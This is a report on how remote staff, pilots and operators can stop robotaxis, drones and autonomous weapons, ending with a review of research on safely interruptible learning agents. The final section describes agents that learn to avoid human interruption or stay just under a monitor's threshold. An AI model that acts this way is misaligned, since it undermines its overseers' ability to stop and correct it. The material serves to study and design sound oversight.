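The first draft required a permit for both remote drivers and remote assistants. Companies objected that an assistant does not perform the driving task, and the DMV agreed, adding that assistants often change jobs and that individual permits would be an unnecessary burden. The permit mainly lets the department monitor a person's driving record, which is less relevant to whether an assistant can judge a junction from a camera image than to how well a remote driver drives. Omitting the fatigue requirement for assistants is harder to defend, because a tired assistant can misread an image as easily as a tired driver can.

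The rules limit working hours only for remote drivers of heavy trucks, who may drive for 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. California's human taxi drivers may not drive for more than 12 hours in 24 without a six-hour break, but remote drivers of robotaxis have no such limit, according to the Assembly's paper. The DMV told the Assembly that it accepts foreign driving licences, so remote staff can work outside the United States.

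Distance adds some delay to the signal, although the quality of the network may matter more. California requires a company to include the average and maximum delay between the car and the assistant in its safety case, and to describe how it tested the system with those delays. This gives the DMV figures that the UN rules do not explicitly require. But California sets no upper limit on the delay, so the DMV has to judge each company's figures itself.

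The rules also set no minimum ratio of assistants to cars, so a company can reduce its staff as its cars improve. The company must tell the DMV how it assigns requests and how it decides how many assistants to have available, but an outsider cannot learn from the regulation whether a fleet of 4,000 cars has 400 assistants or 40.

### Restricting a whole fleet

Until 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it had taken action against just two companies. In August 2023, after cars run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, repeatedly froze or blocked emergency crews, the DMV negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet because it had no power to order one.

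It can now order a company to run fewer cars each day, stay out of certain areas or road types, avoid certain weather, operate for fewer hours, or put a test driver or support worker back in the car. The press release also mentions speed, which the regulation does not name, but the regulation's list is explicitly open, so a speed limit would fit. California's freeway ban on Waymo in November 2026 was a restriction of this kind.

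The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before imposing a restriction, but it can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. An immediate restriction stays in force while the company waits for a hearing, which the DMV must arrange within 21 days of a request. To have the restriction lifted, the company submits data showing how it dealt with the problem.

An open federal recall of the driving system also allows the DMV to immediately suspend the recalled vehicles, but not the rest of the fleet. For an ordinary carmaker, that might be one model among many, but a robotaxi company that runs the same software in every car can have its whole fleet recalled at once, as apparently happened to Waymo in November. The DMV does not have to suspend recalled vehicles, and parking thousands of cars over a minor fault would make little sense.

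California's rules also cover driverless cars owned by private individuals. The manufacturer must not allow the automated driving system in such a car to operate on public roads until the car has every available update that the rules require. In practice, the manufacturer needs a way to keep the system switched off in a car it does not own.

Police officers can leave a notice of noncompliance in a driverless car that breaks a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent. There is no set penalty. The California State Assembly paper also notes that police need not send the DMV a copy and that it is unclear how they could check that the company forwarded the notice.

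Companies must now report immobilizations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot go on without a human driver. They must also say whether several of their cars were stuck at the same time. These reports partly replace the old "disengagement" reports.

### How Texas does it

Texas requires much less in advance. Since 28 May 2026, under a 2025 law, a company has needed authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to carry passengers or freight without a human driver. The company certifies, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the ADS fails. It also gives the state police a plan that explains how responders can contact a "fleet support specialist", tell whether the car is driving itself, and remove it from the road.

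The law does not set a response time for the specialist or a ratio of specialists to cars. The Texas department can restrict or suspend a company's authorization if its vehicles endanger the public, a power similar to California's. Cities cannot add the missing requirements because a 2017 Texas law bars them from regulating automated vehicles.

### Germany's technical supervisor

German law gives the remote worker a defined legal role. A 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act requires every vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate it from outside and approve manoeuvres. The vehicle must be able to drive without this person's constant attention. When it meets something that it could pass only by breaking a traffic rule, such as a lorry parked beside a solid white line, the procedure is as follows:

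1. The vehicle puts itself in a minimal risk condition.
2. It proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor and sends the data needed to judge the situation.
3. The supervisor approves the manoeuvre or withholds approval.
4. If the supervisor approves, the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself.

The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre, which the vehicle must check. If the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, the vehicle must refuse it and go to a minimal risk condition. Supervisors and passengers can, however, deactivate the vehicle at any time, and it must then bring itself to a minimal risk condition.

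A German vehicle must do the same if it loses its radio connection. This is a sensible precaution for one shuttle bus, but with a large fleet, a failure of the mobile network could stop every vehicle in the district at once, when supervisors could not reach any of them. The law sets no limit on how many vehicles one person may supervise. Its implementing ordinance initially required supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, which is far more than California requires of a remote assistant.

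### Britain's licensed operators

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates responsibility for how a vehicle drives from responsibility for a journey with nobody in charge on board. A licensed operator holds the second role, with a general responsibility to detect and respond to problems during the journey. One company can hold both roles. If a taxi firm bought cars from a supplier and ran them from its own control room, this division would make the firm clearly responsible for failing to notice a stranded car.

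Ministers have to set the Act's licensing conditions in regulations, and the Act itself contains no staffing ratio or response time. In June 2025 the government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, and to allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. The Act also addresses the dispute over disclosure by making it a criminal offence, in some circumstances, to give the authorities false safety information or to withhold safety information from them. Senior managers can be liable.

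### China's one-to-three ratio

Trial guidelines issued by China's Ministry of Transport in December 2023 allow fully autonomous taxis to operate with remote safety officers instead of someone on board, with at least one officer for every three vehicles. The taxis must operate in designated areas and with the city government's consent. Buses need a driver or safety officer on board.

At that ratio, a company with 3,000 taxis on the road would need 1,000 officers on duty, which is expensive and removes much of the saving from not employing drivers. The ratio does help in a mass failure. In the earlier example, 67 officers instead of 20 would handle the 200 stranded cars. At five minutes per car, they would finish in about 15 minutes instead of 50.

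A ratio of officers to cars is easy to inspect, but it doesn't show whether the officers can handle the work. Three cars that constantly need help could fully occupy one officer, while thirty that rarely need it might not. A better rule would probably limit how long a stranded car may wait, including when many cars fail at once, and let the company decide how many officers it needs.

### Is advice driving?

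California decided not to require permits for remote assistants on the grounds that the car does the driving and that advising it is not driving. Companies make the same claim in Washington. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that remote staff guide the cars but do not drive them. He also acknowledged that some of these staff work in the Philippines.

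Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to several companies that month to ask about their remote staff. He wants companies to disclose how they use these workers and wants federal standards for the work. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that a remote assistant's mistake can contribute to a crash even if the assistant never touches a control.

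The disagreement depends largely on what the car does with a wrong answer from an assistant. If an assistant tells a car that a junction is clear and the car still checks for itself, the mistake may only delay it by a few seconds. If the car relies on the assistant because its own sensors could not tell, the assistant has in effect made the driving decision. German law requires the vehicle to check a supervisor's manoeuvre and refuse a dangerous one. California's definition has no such check. It also lets assistants give the car revised goals and requires that they be able to stop it. These powers are hard to describe as mere advice, since a stop in the fast lane can cause a crash without anyone steering.

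The companies have a stronger case against publishing staffing figures. A high number of assistants per car might mean that the cars need a lot of help, or that the company is cautious, so publishing the number alone could penalise cautious companies. That is a reason to publish more data, including how often cars signal for help and how long they wait for it, rather than none.

The federal government does not license remote assistants or set staffing rules for them. NHTSA collects crash reports, and its updated guidance, still open for comment, will be voluntary. A House subcommittee advanced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026, but the full committee and both chambers have yet to vote on it. The bill would require companies to prepare a safety case and would limit what states may demand of driving systems. California's rule on answering times would probably survive that limit more easily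 than an equipment rule would, because states have traditionally regulated how people operate vehicles and left vehicle design to the federal government.

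## What aviation and military rules require for halting drones

Robotaxi rules divide the power to stop a car among passengers, remote staff and emergency officials, whereas aviation law gives the power over a drone mainly to the remote pilot responsible for the flight. This arrangement works well when the pilot has only one drone to watch and can see it. Regulators are now deciding how much of it to keep for drones that fly out of sight in large numbers.

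### Flights that a pilot cannot interrupt

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* sorts drone flights into three categories by risk. "Open" flights need no permission, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kg, stay within 120 metres of the ground and normally remain in the pilot's sight. "Specific" flights exceed one of these limits, so the operator must get an authorisation based on a risk assessment or, for a few standard types of flight, file a declaration. "Certified" flights, such as those carrying passengers, require certificates for the aircraft and the operator. A delivery drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight usually belongs in the specific category.

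The regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. By that definition, a delivery drone whose software flies the whole route is not autonomous if a pilot can still order it to return.

The specific category can include autonomous operations. The operator must properly allocate the tasks that a pilot would otherwise perform, including discontinuing any flight that endangers people or other aircraft. If nobody can intervene, that task presumably falls to software. EU law therefore always requires a way to stop a dangerous flight, but it does not always require that a person be able to do so.

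### Drones that must carry a means of ending the flight

A companion regulation, 2019/945, sets technical requirements for drones with class labels from C0 to C6. In the May 2025 consolidated version (European Union, 2025), classes C5 and C6 must give the pilot a way to terminate the flight. Both classes are for standard scenarios, in which the operator files a declaration instead of seeking authorisation. C5 drones fly within the pilot's sight over ground that the operator controls, including in towns. C6 drones may fly out of sight, but only over controlled ground in sparsely populated areas.

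The termination mechanism must force the drone down and prevent it from moving sideways under power. The mechanism and its trigger must be independent of the autopilot, which makes sense because a pilot is most likely to need them when the autopilot has failed. A C6 drone, which may reach 50 m/s, must also have a system that keeps it inside a programmed volume of airspace, and the termination mechanism must be independent of that system too. An accessories kit can turn a C3 drone into a C5, but the kit may not change the drone's software.

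A C5 drone also needs a device to soften its impact, such as a parachute, partly so that pilots will be less reluctant to bring it down. CEN's *Aerospace series* (2023), a draft European standard for termination systems, notes that fear of losing the aircraft may stop pilots from triggering the system in time. It therefore defines the device as one that prevents damage beyond repair.

The rules for C5 flights leave the pilot little time to react. The drone must fly at less than 5 m/s, and its planned flight area must be surrounded by a margin of at least 10 metres. The pilot must terminate the flight if the drone may go beyond the margin. According to CEN, noticing a problem and reacting to it typically takes 3 seconds. A drone flying at 5 m/s covers 15 metres in that time, so a pilot who waited until it had entered a 10-metre margin would act too late. The operator needs either a wider margin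 or a pilot who anticipates problems. The pilot may fly only one drone at a time and must check before each flight that the termination mechanism works.

A ground risk buffer surrounds the margin, leaving room for a terminated drone to fall. For drones of up to 10 kg, the buffer must be at least 15 metres wide for flights up to 60 metres high, and 25 metres for flights up to 120 metres. These minimums roughly match a free fall. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that lost power while flying horizontally at 5 m/s would travel about 17.5 metres from the lower height and 25 metres from the higher one. For heavier drones, the minimums are 30 and 60 metres for the same height limits.

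A parachute changes this calculation. If it lowered the drone from 60 metres at 5 m/s, the descent would take 12 seconds, and a wind of 5 m/s would carry the drone about 60 metres. The drone would land gently, but it could land well outside a 15-metre buffer, among people who had not agreed to be near it. For flights that need authorisation, *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), tells operators to recalculate the buffer if a parachute changes how the drone descends.

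### From size and population to containment

Operators who need an authorisation usually assess the risk with SORA, a method developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. One step sets a containment level, which determines how reliably the drone must stay in its permitted area and come down if it leaves. Suppose a drone 2.5 metres across, with a top speed of 30 m/s, is to fly over countryside with fewer than 500 people per square kilometre.

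1. The drone's size and the population below it give a ground risk class of 5. A parachute of medium robustness, the middle of three grades, reduces this to 4.
2. The drone flies low in uncontrolled airspace away from airports, which puts it in the second-lowest of four classes of collision risk. The two classes together give an assurance level, or SAIL, of III on a scale from I to VI. Higher levels demand stronger evidence that the drone will stay under control.
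3. The operator calculates how far the drone could stray, which the method takes as three minutes at top speed: 30 × 180 = 5,400 metres. The result may not be less than 5 km or more than 35 km.
4. The operator estimates the average population of the surrounding area, say 1,000 to 4,000 people per square kilometre, and finds no outdoor gathering of more than 40,000 people within 1 km.
5. The required containment level is low.

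The last three steps follow an example in JARUS's *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024). The levels below apply to drones of up to 3 metres where buildings in the surrounding area give people some shelter. The two columns with a density limit assume no nearby gathering exceeds 40,000 people.

| SAIL | Under 5,000 people per km² | Under 50,000 people per km² | Any density, gatherings of 40,000 to 400,000 | Any density, gatherings above 400,000 |
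|---|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | Low | Medium | High | Not allowed in this category |
| III | Low | Low | Medium | Not allowed in this category |
| IV | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| V–VI | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Containment requirements fall as the SAIL rises, because an operator at a higher level already has to show that the drone is unlikely to escape. Adding a safety feature can therefore raise the containment requirement. A high-robustness parachute would give the example drone a second point of credit and bring it down to SAIL II, with lighter obligations overall. But if the surrounding area had 8,000 people per square kilometre, the drone would then need medium containment instead of the low containment required at SAIL III.

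Using an average population density is open to question. A circle with a radius of 5.4 km covers about 90 square kilometres. If a town of 80,000 people occupied 10 square kilometres and the rest held 100 people per square kilometre, the average would be just under 1,000. JARUS justifies averaging by assuming that a runaway drone flies in a random direction for a random time. That assumption is less convincing if the wind usually blows towards the town or the drone's route already heads towards it.

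In the British version of SORA, all three containment levels require keeping the drone in its permitted volume of air, ending the flight if it leaves, and defining a ground risk buffer. The UK CAA's *COR*, the aviation regulator's list of containment requirements, also requires the drone to come down inside the buffer at medium and high containment.

Low containment can require little evidence. Slides by EASA (2023) describe low assurance as a declaration and medium assurance as a declaration supported by data. For the example drone, the operator's declaration may be the only evidence that the flight would end as planned. In 2022, EASA also began accepting declarations for what it then called enhanced containment, which applied to drones near densely populated areas or airports, according to sUAS News' *EASA publishes AMC for “enhanced containment” provisions* (2022).

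### What American rules ask of the pilot

Most small commercial drones in the United States fly under Part 107 of the federal aviation rules, in force since 2016. The remote pilot must be able to direct the aircraft well enough to obey the rules, and must ensure that it would pose no undue hazard if control were lost for any reason. Part 107 does not require a separate termination mechanism or a particular response to a lost link, so the pilot is responsible for the outcome and largely free to choose the equipment. One person may fly only one drone at a time and must keep it in sight, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* notes that this is a serious limitation after a disaster, when the area to inspect may stretch for dozens of miles.

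Part 108, which the FAA proposed on 7 August 2025, would replace individual waivers with a standard route to approval for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. It was not yet final in early December 2026. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reported that the FAA sent the final text to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July. The legal deadline for publishing it was 7 December, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. A senior Department of Transportation official quoted in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* said the final rule would be very close to what the public had already seen.

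The proposal has no remote pilot in the Part 107 sense. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the whole operation, and flight coordinators would watch the drones and intervene when necessary. Software would fly the drones, so coordinators would intervene by giving simple commands, such as to land, rather than steering by hand. Manufacturers would have to build in a predictable response to a lost link. Drones would stay below 400 feet and take off from access-controlled sites, with FAA-approved boundaries, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*.

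The proposal would limit the size of some fleets but would not set one ratio of coordinators to drones for the whole industry. A company delivering packages under a permit, the simpler of two kinds of approval, could have up to 100 active drones, and a larger fleet would need a certificate. Like China's staffing ratio for robotaxis, a fleet limit does not account for workload, and a company could in principle assign very few people to 100 drones.

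Much of the argument over Part 108 has been about which aircraft must give way. Drones would have right of way over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The crew of such an aircraft would have to avoid a small drone that they might not see and could not order to move. Many commenters objected to the rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026), and the FAA reopened the question in January 2026.

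### Four responses to a lost link

Each of the usual preset responses to a lost link suits some situations and creates a hazard in others.

| Response | Works well when | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Navigation works and the way back is clear | Hitting an obstacle or crossing other traffic; many drones arriving together |
| Hover | The interruption is short | Running down the battery; blocking a helicopter's path |
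| Land on the spot | The ground below is empty | Coming down on a road, on water or beside people with the rotors turning |
| Terminate the flight | The drone is out of control or leaving its area | Falling on someone, or drifting under a parachute |

Manufacturers often combine these, so a drone might hover briefly, then fly home, and land early if the battery runs low. Under EU rules, a class C3 drone must have a reliable and predictable method of recovering the link and, if that fails, must end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on other people. Class C4 excludes most automation, and its drones may respond to a lost link much more crudely, by moving their controls to a fixed position set in advance.

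Returning to base is probably the best choice for a single drone with a good map, but it is harder when a network failure affects a whole fleet. If 60 drones flew back to a depot with two landing pads, and each landing took a minute, the last pair would wait half an hour, which is longer than many small drones can stay in the air. The operator could assign some of them to other landing sites, but would have to do so before take-off, because nobody could reach the drones during the failure.

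A lost link can also disable the pilot's termination command. The EU rules require the termination mechanisms on C5 and C6 drones to be independent of the autopilot, but they do not expressly require a second radio. If the termination and flight control commands used the same link, one failure could block both. CEN's draft allows for automatic termination, which would still work after the link was lost, but software would then trigger the drop without a pilot's command.

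### How engineers test termination systems and parachutes

The draft European standard covers the reliability of the termination system, its independence from the rest of the drone, the descent and the force of the impact. It defines reliability as the probability that termination works when it should, and explicitly excludes accidental activations. This is strange, because an accidental activation drops a working drone on whatever is below. The draft also excludes cybersecurity, although anyone who could forge the termination command could bring the drone down.

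ASTM F3322, an American parachute standard, requires repeated deployments in flight under different kinds of failure. ParaZero, an Israeli manufacturer, tested a parachute under this standard with 45 deployments across five failure scenarios. Even if all 45 succeeded, they would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 6.4%, assuming the tests resemble real emergencies. Showing a rate below 1% would take about 300 deployments without a failure.

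SORA gives credit for parachutes in points of ground risk. EASA equates one point with a reduction in risk of roughly 90%, so two points would mean about 99%. Forty-five successful deployments could reasonably support a claim of one point if the parachute also slowed the drone enough, but they could not by themselves support a claim of two.

American rules on flying over people limit how badly a falling drone may injure someone. The injury must be no worse than one caused by a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds of energy (15 joules), or 25 foot-pounds (34 joules) for a category with tighter restrictions on where the drone may fly. A 2 kg drone that transferred all its energy to the person it hit would have to descend at no more than 3.9 m/s to meet the first limit, or 5.8 m/s to meet the second. A drone that bends or breaks on impact transfers less energy, so it could descend somewhat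 faster. A 2 kg drone falling from 60 metres without a parachute would have nearly 1,200 joules.

A parachute also needs height to work. If it took 1.5 seconds to open, the drone would first fall about 11 metres, so a drone delivering a parcel from just above the rooftops might hit the ground before the parachute slowed it much. A later section covers incident investigations, including cases in which termination failed or did harm.

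### Ending an attack under Directive 3000.09

The commander of an armed drone may need to stop its attack as well as its flight. On many military drones, a remote operator controls both. But an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

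US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack or to be able to stop one at every moment. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing. The directive also requires clear procedures for switching the system's functions on and off.

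A weapon that has lost its link cannot ask for input, so it must stop when it reaches one of its limits, but it may continue until then. A drone ordered to search two square kilometres for 20 minutes could attack in the nineteenth minute, long after losing contact with its operator, and still comply with this rule. The directive's original 2012 version was stricter about semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It barred such weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets if communications were lost.

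### Why jamming favours drones that need no link

A jammer drowns out an operator's commands with a stronger signal on the same frequency. Radio signals in open space weaken with the square of distance, so a jammer near the target has an advantage over a distant operator. If the drone is 10 km from the operator and 500 metres from the jammer, the operator is 20 times as far away. With equal power and similar antennas, the jammer's signal is then 400 times as strong when it reaches the drone. This advantage grows as the drone approaches the target, and hills or buildings may block the operator's signal in the final descent even without jamming.

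To counter radio jamming, an attacker can use a stronger transmitter, change frequencies or connect the drone to its operator by a long optical fibre. The fibre is immune to jamming and preserves human control, but it adds weight, limits range and can snag or break. Alternatively, the operator can choose a target and have the drone's software track it. This needs only modest autonomy, since a person still selects the target, but the operator can no longer call off the attack. At 25 m/s, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds, long enough for a civilian to come into view or a soldier to surrender.

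The next step is to let the drone find another target on its own if it loses the first one. Jamming gives armies a reason to do this too, because an enemy with a good jammer can defeat a drone that turns back whenever it loses contact.

### The UN talks in November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. The parties instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

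About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which cites The Guardian. Ukraine is fighting under heavy jamming, so its position suggests that military need and support for legal limits can go together.

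The outcome is weaker than the finished treaty the UN Secretary-General had called for by the end of 2026. It is still some progress, because the experts now have to draft something. Existing humanitarian law applies in the meantime, but it does not specifically require a stop command.

### Should a person always hold a live veto?

The main argument for a live veto is that circumstances can change after launch. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. If a school bus turns into the road, an attack that met these requirements at launch can violate them seconds later. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes it harder to comply with these rules. A veto also makes it easier to hold someone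 responsible, because an identifiable person could have stopped the attack.

Opponents reply that a veto depends on a communications link that the enemy will try to break. If every weapon had to turn back when it lost the link, breaking the link would be an easy defence. Some defensive systems have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, too little time for a person to judge each shot. A person supervising dozens of attacks may stop paying attention to any of them, which would make the veto ineffective. Armies have long used missiles that nobody can recall after launch, although a person normally chooses the target shortly before.

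Human control over a weapon depends heavily on what the weapon does when it receives no signal. Under a strict veto, the attack goes ahead unless someone objects, so a jammed link removes the protection just when the situation is most confused. If the weapon instead needs a person's approval, a jammed link stops the attack. Requiring approval protects civilians much better, but it puts an army at a much greater disadvantage. Operators of civil drones seldom face this choice, since they can usually accept a cancelled delivery.

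A universal rule requiring human approval would be hard to defend for a ship shooting down missiles over open sea. The case for requiring approval is much stronger for a drone hunting people in a town, where mistakes are likely and a delay of a few seconds is often tolerable. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, makes a similar distinction. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or are outside meaningful human control, and to restrict the others.

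## Mathematical proofs about learning agents that can be interrupted

Laws on cars and drones specify what a stop command must do, but they generally do not address whether a learned controller will behave differently after people have stopped it a few thousand times. Since 2016, computer scientists have proved theorems about this for idealised agents. The theorems show fairly exactly which details of a learning method determine whether interruptions change an agent's behaviour.

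### What counts as an interruption

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) begins with a warehouse robot that has the same problem as the delivery vehicle described earlier. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. The owner set these rewards correctly, but rain forces a person to shut the robot down on half of its outdoor trips, so it wrongly learns to stay inside.

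Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a change to the robot's action, not as an event in its surroundings. An interruption then has three parts:

- A trigger, I, determines from events so far whether an interruption should begin. It may be a person's signal or an automatic detector, for example of a cliff edge.
- A probability, θ, determines how often the agent obeys once the trigger has fired.
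- An imposed policy, π^INT, selects the agent's actions during the interruption, such as braking or backing away from the edge.

If π(a) is the probability that the agent would choose action a by itself, the probability that it actually takes a is

θ·I·π^INT(a) + (1 − θ·I)·π(a)

When the trigger fires (I = 1) and θ is 0.9, the agent follows the imposed policy nine times in ten.

Suppose that operators interrupt an agent throughout its training and then stop. The definition of a safely interruptible agent compares the reward that the agent's own policy would collect from that moment on with the most that any policy could collect from the same point without interruptions. The agent is safely interruptible if, for every trigger and every imposed policy, some schedule of θ that rises to 1 makes the gap between the two shrink to zero as training continues. A weaker version requires only that the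 average gap shrink to zero.

This test does not check whether the agent obeys, because θ already fixes how often it does, so an agent could pass in a car whose stop button had a broken wire.

### Two roads and two learning methods

A method called Sarsa differs from Q-learning in a single term. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), one for each action a in each state s, and update it after each step:

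- Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)]
- Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward, s′ the next state, α the learning rate and γ the discount on later rewards. Q-learning uses the highest value available in the next state, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes there.

Suppose a vehicle at a junction can take a long road worth 6 points or a short road. On the short road it can continue, for 10 points, or stop, for 0. An operator forces it to stop on half of its short-road trips. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.1, and suppose both methods currently value the short road at 10 when the operator halts a trip.

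Sarsa uses the value of stopping, so its estimate falls to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. If half of all trips are halted, the estimate settles around 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is below the long road's 6, so the vehicle learns to take the long road. Q-learning uses the value of continuing, which was still the best option on the short road, so its estimate stays at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10 despite the halt.

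Orseau and Armstrong make a small change to Sarsa and call the result Safe Sarsa. When Safe Sarsa updates its table, it draws the next action from the agent's own policy, even if the operator imposed a different one. Assuming a finite world and enough exploration, they prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not.

Q-learning has this immunity only if the training data records the stop as the action taken. In the delivery vehicle example, a halted trip counted as a trip down the street that earned nothing. If the training data also records that the vehicle continued and received 0, the value of continuing falls to 5 and Q-learning avoids the road too. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test problems, makes the same distinction between overriding an agent's action and forcing it to stay where it is.

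If a drone's termination mechanism is independent of the autopilot, as EU rules require for some classes, the autopilot may not record that a person intervened. Engineers then have to add the intervention to the log before using the flight as training data.

### Why the button must sometimes fail

If an operator halted every trip on the short road, the vehicle would never get to continue, so it could not learn the value of doing so. The proofs therefore let the agent ignore some stop commands during training. Under one permitted schedule, the agent obeys a stop command with probability θ = 1 − c′/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c′ is a constant between 0 and 1. With c′ = 1, the agent still ignores about 7% of stop commands after a million steps. Setting c′ to 0.01 reduces this to 0.07%, but the agent then learns much more slowly about situations in which operators always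 intervene.

Regulators are unlikely to approve a car designed to ignore one stop command in fourteen, so this kind of training belongs in a simulator. On the road, θ would have to be 1 from the start. Q-learning could still fill in its table if, in every kind of situation, operators sometimes let the car continue, but the guarantee would no longer cover every possible trigger.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) criticises this dependence on a slow enough schedule and proposes an alternative. When someone presses the button, the learning system is switched to a simulated world where it seems to carry on and earn rewards, while people handle the real machine. This works only if the simulation closely resembles the real world, and switching back is difficult in traffic because the positions of vehicles and people will have changed in the meantime.

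### Which methods learn to avoid the operator

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any difference between the action an agent selects and the action it carries out, whether the cause is an operator, a software limit or a damaged motor. It shows that an agent's response depends on what its learning method optimises.

| Method | What it uses to value an action | Long-run response to interruptions |
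|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best action available next | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa (in effect Safe Sarsa) | A next action drawn from its own policy | Ignores them |
| Ordinary Sarsa | The next action actually carried out | Avoids situations that lead to them |
| Direct search for the highest reward | The total reward of each trial | Avoids them by any available means |

Virtual Sarsa is an on-policy method, but it is no more affected by interruptions than Q-learning is. The explanation researchers had often given for Q-learning, that it is off-policy and so can learn about one way of behaving while following another, is therefore incomplete.

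Direct search includes evolution strategies, which try many variants of a controller and keep those that score best. Such a method can adapt to interventions by favouring controllers that go where nobody is likely to intervene, or controllers that no longer trigger the intervention. For instance, if a software monitor halts a car for sharp steering, the search might favour steering that stays just below the monitor's threshold.

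Langlois and Everitt point out that learning methods that ignore interruptions also fail to avoid self-damage. Suppose a rough track tended to damage a vehicle's steering, so that it later turned left when the controller selected right. Q-learning would treat the wrong turns like an operator's interventions and value the track as though the steering still worked.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all learning methods can be made safely interruptible, giving policy search, which adjusts a controller directly to increase its reward, as an example. They proved a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an ideal agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being stopped, though no computer could run the agent.

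### Adam and Bob

A vehicle trained with Q-learning does not learn to account for its own interruptions, but it can learn to account for another vehicle's, because those are part of its environment. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam rides in the front car and Bob in the one behind, which cannot pass. Both cars receive rewards for arriving quickly and a small penalty for driving too close to the vehicle ahead.

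Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. Bob never intervenes. But when Bob's car is very close, Adam does not brake, for fear of a collision. If Bob's car typically loses 3 points a trip to Adam's braking and the penalty for following closely is 1 point, it gains 2 points by following closely, so it learns to do that. One day there is snow on the road and Adam needs to slow down, but he cannot do so safely because Bob's car is right behind him.

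Adam's brake pedal works throughout the example, and Bob's car needs no concept of Adam or of interruption for the problem to arise. Testing either car alone would probably miss it. El Mhamdi and colleagues add that a malicious Adam could use his brake to teach the car behind him a dangerous habit.

### The conditions for several agents

With several agents, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so there may be no fixed optimum to compare with. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility by how the agents learn instead of by where they end up. It has two conditions:

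- **Exploration continues.** Some schedule of θ rises to 1 and still lets the agents try every combination of actions in every state, over and over without end.
- **Learning steps do not depend on θ.** Given the agents' current tables, the state and the action, each possible change to a table is equally likely however often operators interrupt. In symbols, P(Q_{t+1} | Q_t, s, a, θ) = P(Q_{t+1} | Q_t, s, a).

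This definition is weaker than the one for a single agent. Interruptions may still make some situations more common than others. If the cars could settle into several stable patterns, such as all yielding at a junction or all pushing through, interruptions could make one pattern more likely. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge this.

Theorem 1 gives schedules that satisfy the exploration condition, including one in which each agent explores with probability ε = c/log t, where c is another constant of at most 1. The proof counts only moments when all the agents explore at once and nobody interrupts any of them. If ε is 0.07, two cars explore together in about 0.5% of steps, but ten cars do so in about three steps in a trillion. Joint exploration can therefore happen "infinitely often" and still be extremely rare. The schedules are designed for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent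 at every step, and El Mhamdi and colleagues expect faster ones to work in practice.

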